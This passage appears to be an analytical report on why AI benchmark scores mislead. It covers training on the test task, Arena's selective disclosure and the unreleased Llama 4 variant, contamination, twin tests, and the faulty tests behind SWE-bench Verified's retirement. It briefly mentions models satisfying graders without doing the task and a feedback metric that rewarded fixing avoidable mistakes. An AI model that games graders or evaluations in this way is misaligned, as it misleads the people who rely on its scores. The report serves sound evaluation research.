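| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning (points) | Gap after the same fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
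| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new, so leaked answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead on those two tests. The lead still disappeared after fine-tuning. So replacing an exposed test with a new one may do little to correct for differences in preparation if both tests involve the same kind of task.

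On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, newer models stayed significantly ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data did not match these tests well enough, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They offer a similar explanation for MATH, whose questions contain many more typeset formulas than the practice problems, but they did not test it, so some of the lead on harder mathematics could be real.

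### Model families and sudden abilities

Differences in preparation for a test can also make one developer's models look better than another's. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and all the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Pythia's developers had trained it on curated text that probably contained few test-like questions, whereas Qwen's had included instruction data. After the same fine-tuning, the three families scored about the same for a given amount of compute. Across all 56 models, this fine-tuning changed a model's MMLU rank by an average of 4.8 places and by as many as 16.

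The adjustment also made recent progress look smaller. For each level of compute, the researchers recorded the best score any model had reached and measured how far newer models had raised that score. After fine-tuning, the improvement was about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

The same practice also affects what researchers call emergence, where some abilities seem to appear suddenly with scale. Small models do no better than chance, and accuracy then climbs steeply beyond a certain size. These jumps make it hard to predict what a larger model can do. In the equation, the jump happens at the threshold $c_e$.

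Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tracked how the threshold changed as they gave the older models more practice. On MMLU, it was initially $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly the compute used to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, it fell to $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, about the compute for a Pythia model with 410 million. A straight line fitted to all the scores, with no threshold, explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after. GSM8K showed a similar but weaker pattern.

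Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues had earlier attributed emergence to the scoring rule. Accuracy gives no credit until the right answer becomes the model's first choice, so steady improvement can look like a jump. They recommended measures such as the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each answer. On MMLU, the jump remained even with the Brier score. It was absent from cloze tests of ARC and HellaSwag, but converting those tests to multiple choice made it appear. Small models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge but could not yet handle the format. The same can't be assumed of GSM8K, because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems might teach a small model something it did not know.

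### What equal scores after fine-tuning mean

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes everywhere took it up. The researchers assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so they propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

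The analogy works best where the preparation is useful in itself. Being able to read a list of options and choose one makes a model more useful, and the skill might help with sorting documents or filling in forms. But most people who quote an MMLU score treat it as a measure of knowledge. As a measure of knowledge, the scores overstated the newer models' lead by several points, even though the models had really learned to do what the test required.

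Equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could reach the newer ones' level on these tests with a small amount of extra training. The original lead is therefore poor evidence that the newer models' developers had found a better way to pretrain models. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model should give that lead little weight.

Newer models were still better as released. A person who wanted help with school mathematics in early 2024 and couldn't fine-tune a model would have been right to prefer one that scored 19 points higher. The field was also still advancing, because the comparison is between models with equal compute, and developers were using more of it. They had also learned to make small models perform as well as older, larger ones. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

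The two main benchmarks also support different conclusions about ability. For MMLU, the cloze test separates knowledge of the subject from skill with the format, and the newer models were ahead almost entirely because of the format. GSM8K has no equivalent check. A model has to write out a solution, and practising hundreds of thousands of similar problems could improve its arithmetic and planning as well as its presentation. The older models may have caught up by learning the same mathematics later. Equal scores don't show how much of that practice carries over to mathematics in general, and in the effort model, the amount that carries over determined whether a target did harm.

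The GSM8K result is also less certain than the half-point gap suggests. In a separate causal analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than training on the test task. The estimates were close to zero for both benchmarks, but the 95% margin of error was about two points for MMLU and six for GSM8K, so the newer models could still have a real advantage of several points in mathematics.

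That analysis depends on two assumptions. The first is that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The older models resembled newer ones after fine-tuning, which gives this some support. The second is that the researchers fine-tuned the models enough that it no longer mattered how much similar data each had already seen. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that this was at least roughly true for those two benchmarks.

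### Ranking models after equal preparation

Two of the same researchers later turned the adjustment into a general ranking method. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark's test. They call the result a ranking of potential rather than out-of-the-box performance.

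They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The average $\tau$ between benchmarks was 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as released and 0.76 after equal fine-tuning. On average, then, two benchmarks put two models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, which might be expected to agree anyway, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

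Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between benchmarks disappears once all models have had the same preparation. Many of the different strengths that people use to explain this disagreement may therefore just be differences in what developers trained their models on. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models with more pretraining compute scored higher on it.

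They considered whether fine-tuning had created this consistency artificially. For base models, they compared the final rankings with how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research papers. The average $\tau$ was 0.78, so the order was largely present before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, presumably because instruction tuning improves test performance but makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

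The method has been tested under favourable conditions. Almost all of the 24 benchmarks work by comparing the probabilities of given answers, and Zhang and colleagues left out six candidate benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement must come from ranking big models above small ones, which is easy. Comparing two models of similar size from competing developers would be a harder test.

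The method also measures a model's potential, while an ordinary leaderboard measures its current performance. A company should care about potential if it wants to adapt an open model to its own documents, but about current performance if it wants to use a chatbot tomorrow. Many recent benchmarks come without training data, and some commercial developers make it hard to fine-tune their models, so the method would be difficult to apply to most of the models at the top of today's rankings.

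### Practice tasks for agents

To train agents, developers build practice tasks that work much like the tests. A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, a set of actions the model can take, such as running commands or clicking buttons, and a program that grades the results. An agent benchmark needs the same parts, and Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that the same environment can be used for training or testing. An employee of a company that builds these environments estimated that requests for training outnumbered those for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one.

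*SETA* (2026) traces how researchers extended the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems checked by automatic tests, into large training collections. One of the earliest open collections, SWE-Gym, had 2,438 tasks, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026). *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduced OpenSWE, which has 45,320 environments from 12,800 software projects. Its creators trained models on about 10,000 of the best environments, and the larger model solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

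Such training clearly raises scores on the matching tests. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a collection of this type raised a Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version covering several programming languages, from about 32% to 42%. The 42% is the highest point of a training curve, so it probably includes some luck.

The market for these tasks is large. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a single task usually costs between 200 and 2,000 dollars, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year. Some environments copy well-known benchmarks, but many imitate office software such as Excel or Slack. Interviewees expected most growth in business tasks and said that coding environments were moving beyond the SWE-bench format towards how engineers actually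 work. This gives some reason to doubt that companies are training only for the tests.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that benchmarks strongly influence training. In *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he says that researchers want good results when a model comes out and so "take inspiration from the evals" when they decide what to train on. He thinks they often do this inadvertently. He compares current models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after only 100 hours. He presents the influence of benchmarks as a possible explanation, based partly on what he has heard about other companies.

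*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether practice for agent tests carries over. The researchers used AI agents to build 1,535 tasks that a model solves by typing commands, in the same format as those in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. To train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt the tasks and kept 2,852 records of its work. Fine-tuning on these records raised the Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46.8% to 60.7%.

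The model also improved on tests of quite different work. It went from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which simulates everyday customer services. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, it went from 86.7% to 93.3%, a difference of only two of the 30 problems. Familiarity with Terminal-Bench doesn't easily explain the larger gains. The OpenSWE paper likewise reports that training on software tasks improved its models' performance in mathematics and science.

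But practising the tasks may not explain all of these gains. Zou and colleagues trained their model to imitate a stronger one, and it might have learned better habits from DeepSeek's work on almost any long task. They also collected the records with Terminus 2, the same agent software they used for the Terminal-Bench tests. Part of the gain on Terminal-Bench could come from learning to use that software, much as older base models gained from learning the multiple-choice format. Comparing their model with one trained on records of the same teacher doing unrelated work in different software would help to separate these explanations.

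The design of the training data seems to matter more than its quantity. A model trained by Zou and colleagues scored three points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than a rival team's version of the same Qwen model, which was trained on more than ten times as many records. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a training recipe that used less than 30% of another team's environments, yet produced gains 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and more than twice as large on a lighter version. The paper also points out that the leading developers have disclosed little about how they design such training.

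Training can resemble a test without having been shaped by it. Lambert argues in his course on post-training that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time. Tests of basic knowledge and chat were popular when developers were building chatbots, and tests of long office tasks became popular once they were building agents. Both the training and the tests may follow from what developers think customers will pay for. SWE-bench is a clearer case of a test influencing training, because later training collections openly adopted its format.

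Equal fine-tuning, which worked well for MMLU, would be much harder to use on agent benchmarks. It relies on models reaching the point where more practice barely helps, and agents do not seem close to that point. Neither OpenSWE nor Zou and colleagues found any sign that gains were levelling off as they added data. If two developers had given their agents very different amounts of practice, a few thousand extra tasks would improve both models without removing the advantage of the one that had practised more. Evaluators would need far more practice data, and running long tasks is expensive. They would also need permission to fine-tune the leading commercial models. Without it, they cannot tell how much of an agent's lead comes from practice that its rivals have not had.

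## How leaderboard submission practices move the rankings

Developers can also raise a model's leaderboard rank without extra training by changing how they submit it. They can test several versions and publish only the best result, known as selective disclosure, or enter a different version from the one they release. The best-documented examples of both come from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes that was then called Chatbot Arena.

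### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena calls each comparison of two unnamed models a battle, and users can vote for either model or for a tie. To turn the votes into ratings, the Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, $r_i = 1000 + 400\log_{10}\pi_i$, which turns this into the formula for chess ratings. A program finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. In effect, it raises a model's rating if the model has won more battles than the rating predicts and lowers it if the model has won fewer, until predicted and actual wins match.

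Suppose model A wins 64 of its 100 battles with B, B wins 64 of its 100 with C, and A never meets C. A's rating will be 100 points above B's, and B's will be 100 points above C's. The 200-point gap between A and C implies that A should win 76% of battles between them.

This kind of inference greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it depends on three conditions. Users must keep making similar requests, because a model that wins at small talk may lose at programming. A chain of battles must connect every model to every other. The published ratings must also be a fair sample, not selected for being high.

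When a model faces opponents about as good as it is, a rating based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, had 4,262 votes, so its standard error was 5.3 points and its 95% margin was about 10, the same margin IT之家 lists.

### Finding the private tests

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how developers used Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined records of about two million battles with old copies of the leaderboard, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of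 a model at once.

The researchers could not tell from public records how common this was, because Arena removes private battles before releasing its data. So they wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The program asked both models who they were, then asked a trivial question, such as whether the Earth is round, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these visits should not have affected the ratings.

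A model labelled "kronus", for example, identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the leaderboard for requests that include images, and found none from academic laboratories.

These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Two of the 27 models attributed to Meta gave the company's name only once each, and the responses of another 14 private models never identified their maker. A few wrong attributions would not change the finding that Meta tested far more versions than most of its competitors. However, the three months came just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta was probably testing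 more models than usual.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose that a developer submits 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and that each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant. Some variants will be lucky in the requests they get and the people who vote. A single variant has only a 16% chance of a rating more than 10 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does is

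$$1 - 0.84^{27} \approx 0.99.$$

If the developer publishes only the highest rating, the expected error is the standard error $\sigma$ times a number $c_N$ that depends on how many variants there are:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest rating}] - \text{true rating} = c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_{27} \approx 2.0.$$

The best of the 27 will therefore score about 20 points too high on average. The excess would be 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty, so most of the advantage comes from the first few. Singh and colleagues use a common approximation, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives 26 points for 27 variants, an overestimate because the formula is inaccurate for so few variants.

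Twenty points can matter a great deal. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, only 19 points separated second place from tenth.

More votes reduce the error. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the best of 27 appears about 13 points too high. If Arena keeps that variant's 3,000 votes after the release and adds 3,000 new ones, its rating is still about 6 points too high. Selective disclosure therefore distorts a rating most just after a launch, which is also when the press and potential customers are most likely to look at it.

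### When the variants differ

At the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models trained in slightly different ways, and some will be better than others at winning votes. Choosing the highest-rated one therefore raises the company's score through real improvement as well as luck.

Suppose that the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that measurement again adds a standard error of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$, and the best one will be about 45 points above the average variant. The share of this lead that reflects real differences is

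$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 10^2} = 0.8.$$

The chosen variant is therefore actually about 36 points better than the average one, and its rating is about 9 points too high. This error is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. It is smaller than the 20-point error for equally good variants because the choice now depends less on luck.

Singh and colleagues call the whole 45 points bias, but only 9 of them are an error for a reader who wants to know how good the published model is. The other 36 still matter for fairness. In one of the paper's simulations, a developer with weaker models on average outranks a stronger rival because it can test several variants and the rival can submit only one. Those 36 points also reflect improvement only at winning Arena votes. If a variant wins because it has a friendlier tone, the developer has learned what voters like, which may not be what its customers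 need.

The size of the effect depends on how much the variants differ, which outsiders know very little about. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although its summary box still gives 100 points for ten. A gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 in the measured ratings.

The only real measurements in the paper come from Cohere's own submissions. In March 2025, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the difference. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This difference is a little more than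 twice its standard error, so the versions probably did differ in quality. However, one pair isn't enough to estimate how much variants usually differ.

### Unequal shares of the data

Each battle also gives the developers involved a real user request. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request the model receives. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to use public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample of their models' battles.

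Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

This was partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google model took part in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected, or 34%. The highest daily figure for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was about 3%. Comparing highest daily figures probably exaggerates the gap, because a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high figure, just as a company that tests many models and discloses only the best result has more chances of an unusually high score.

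To find out whether the data are useful, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena battles supplied none of the training data for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English requests taken from Arena. For each request, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

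| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 112%" is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. This rise of 26 percentage points brought the model level with Llama 3.1 8B in an experiment in which no people voted.

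Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had overfitted to Arena, meaning it had learned the peculiarities of Arena's requests instead of becoming better in general. The experiment can't establish this, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at helping people without learning many new facts. As with other training on the test task, the practice may have taught the model something useful. Testing the three copies on requests from a different chat service would have been more informative.

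There is reason to think some of the gain would be specific to Arena. Its users include many developers and like to ask puzzles. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of requests were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Many requests also recur. Of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with recent data could prepare for some of the next month's requests almost exactly.

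### Models that stop appearing

Arena has to retire older models because users cast a limited number of votes each day. In spring 2025, its software listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, most of them without announcement. By their count, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones.

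Proprietary models were therefore about 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to remain. This difference could arise without favouritism, because Arena gives more battles to the leading models, and most of those were proprietary.

Removing models from a leaderboard can distort the ratings if users' requests change. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so if a model was good at Russian or Chinese but was removed early, its rating would reflect little of that strength.

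In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If both kinds are equally common, B wins 55% of their battles and should lead D by about 35 points. If D is removed while nearly all requests are of the first kind, B's lead stays close to 380 points. In the full simulation, with four models and 2,000 battles, removing D halfway through also changed the order of the other three. The simulation uses win rates chosen to make the problem visible, so it shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distort Arena's.

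### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked on Arena was not the one people could download. The ranked version was labelled "Experimental", and Arena complained that Meta had not made clear that it had tuned this version to give answers people would prefer (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published the results of more than 2,000 battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

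Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote these remarks as an admission of manipulation.

Submitting a different model from the one released does more lasting damage to the rankings than selective disclosure. When a developer publishes only the best of many variants, the error in its rating shrinks as new votes arrive. But if the ranked model isn't the released one, more votes only give a more precise rating of a model that customers can't use. The ranking is corrected only if someone notices the difference and tests the released version.

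### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and defended the way it chooses models for battles. Its objections vary in strength.

- On the advantage from private testing, Arena objected that the simulated gain of over 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone should give the best of 50 equal variants about 14 points, so the two sides differ little about luck. They differ about whether real differences between variants should count as bias. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls helping to select the best model "part of a benchmark's job".
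- On the identical copies of Aya Vision, Arena pointed out that their margins of error overlap. This is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings gains from exactly this kind of chance difference.
- On preferential treatment, Arena replied that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before it began this research, and equal rules help only those who know about them.
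- On the charge that its policy was unstated, Arena pointed to rules it had published in March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the leaderboard, had indeed announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.
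- On open models, Arena said that they accounted for 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%, because the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper now lists the two groups separately, and together they come to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.
- On the 112% gain, Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and doesn't represent its live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the figure. However, rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, so some gain on Arena itself seems likely.

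Arena added that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This reasonably explains the unequal shares of data, but companies that are already ahead still get the most data for improving their next model.

### Arena's rules and ranking in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Judging by its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena has adopted one of them in full and part of another.

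| Recommendation | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Arena reports private results only to the developer, who may withdraw a variant. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | There is no such rule. |
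| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience. |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list. |

Selective disclosure is therefore still possible, but Arena now warns readers about its effects. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked models that their developers tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes. The rules don't include a specific threshold. In its reply to the paper, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, which would apply only to developers who had tested more than ten models in parallel.

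Arena made other changes to address the remaining complaints. In July 2025, it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which reduces how much unequal exposure affects the ratings but widens their margins of error. It also limited how many copies of the most common requests count, so developers gain less by preparing for them. At least 20% of battles must now be between public models.

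The rule that responds most directly to the Llama 4 episode covers models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their official release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that this rule was already in force in April 2026. The April rules also allowed extra exposure for new and leading models, which the current version no longer states explicitly.

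The leaderboard has meanwhile grown much larger. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes across its rankings. In the text ranking for 16–22 November, the top ten models all came from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and their scores were within 26 points of one another. Three of the ten had fewer than 6,000 votes each, while Claude Opus 4.6, in eighth place, had 84,188.

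One of the three was Gemini 4 Neon, which entered in third place with 1,513 points from 5,555 votes. With that many votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would appear about 9 points too high, almost the whole gap between third place and seventh. Nothing suggests that Google chose Neon by picking the top scorer from a set of variants. But the public ranking doesn't show how many variants a developer tried, so readers can't correct for this effect.

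Arena has also started to rank models on evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals from long tasks that people give a model, such as whether they download the files it produces or have to ask again. These measures have also needed fixes. One originally gave credit for correcting a mistake after a user complained, so a model that made no mistakes got none. Arena changed it in September to reward models for getting things right the first time.

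### Privileged access and missing test details

A developer may also have ties to the people who write a test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's results on FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose problems Epoch AI had commissioned from expert mathematicians. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and both organisations had agreed not to disclose this until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

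OpenAI would need to make such a promise only if it could see at least some of the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement undermined the conditions for a trustworthy test. They offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and they accept that intentional misconduct is hard to prove. But keeping the promise would not have removed the advantage entirely. Without training on any test problem, a company that can see a test can find out which kinds of problem its model gets wrong, prepare similar ones, or choose between versions of the model by their scores. Other developers could not do the same, and until the funding became public, readers had no reason to account for this advantage.

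Scores can also be hard to compare when a company doesn't disclose how it ran a test. An agent's score depends on the software that connects the model to its tools (often called a harness), how long it may work, and how many attempts it gets. A model with an even chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. A table that lists this result next to a rival's single-attempt result could show a large difference between two equally good models.

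Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported because the test setups differed. Reiter thinks OpenAI's choices could perhaps be justified but calls the result gaming, because it made comparisons with other systems meaningless. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI meant to mislead. A company may reasonably want to show what its model can do with the best available software, and its score can be correct for that combination. Readers misinterpret the score when they treat it as a measure of the model alone and compare it with results from a different setup.

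Independent leaderboards can reduce this problem by running every model the same way, or at least by labelling the differences. Arena's coding leaderboard, for example, has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the company's Codex harness. Its labels also give the reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. This setting can vary even between Arena's own leaderboards. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was labelled "Max" in the text ranking and "xHigh" in the one for building web pages.

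## Leaked answers and graders that can be exploited

A model can also score higher without getting better at what the test is meant to measure, either because it saw the test's answers in training, which is called contamination, or because it satisfies the grading program without doing the task. Unlike practising on similar questions, memorising an answer helps only with that question.

### How test items reach the training data

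Benchmark creators usually post their questions and answers online for others to use. People then copy them into papers, tutorials and code repositories, and developers who train models on trillions of words from the web collect the copies unintentionally. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks are real bugs from open-source projects, and the bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark was made. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a test in which GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers to MMLU questions 57% of the time.

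Developers try to remove test items from their training data, commonly by deleting documents that share a long run of words with a test question. Suppose the question is "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils does she have left?" A web page might ask, "After handing five pencils to classmates, how many remain for Omar, who had bought four packs of six?" The answer to both is 19, but the texts share no run longer than two words, so the filter would miss the page. It would also miss a translation. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that paraphrases get past such filters, and that test items can also reach a model through other datasets built from a benchmark.

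A filter that looked for similar meaning would catch more paraphrases, but it would also delete a lot of ordinary school mathematics. Outsiders can't run either kind of filter without the training data, which most leading developers keep private.

### Comparing a test with a newly written twin

Researchers can check for contamination without seeing the training data by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a share $m$, which are neither easier nor harder than the rest. Then

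$$\text{old score} = p + m(1-p), \qquad \text{twin score} = p,$$

and the gap is $m(1-p)$. If $p$ is 60% and $m$ is 20%, the model scores 68% on the old test and 60% on the twin. If $p$ is 95%, the same amount of memorising adds only one point. Twin tests are therefore worst at detecting contamination in the strongest models, although it also distorts their scores least.

The best-known twin benchmark is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI published in 2024. It has about 1,200 new problems, which people wrote to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers compared the two sets on measures such as how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions took. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

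If the matched test had simply been harder than GSM8K, the leading models' scores would have fallen too, unless they were close to the maximum. The researchers also found that models which assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions tended to drop further, which points to memorisation. But chance could explain a three-point drop in a single model, because at around 70% accuracy the difference between scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of almost two points.

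More recent comparisons are harder to interpret. OpenAI announced a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but the model scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that 61-point gap could well come from remembering published vulnerabilities, but the gap measures contamination only if the two benchmarks are equally hard.

Another method compares questions within one test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks. The study found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to pretraining data and on those least similar. This method has a similar weakness, because problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

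### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented it as a more reliable version of SWE-bench. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review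 each one.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, roughly three points above the leading models' 80.9%.

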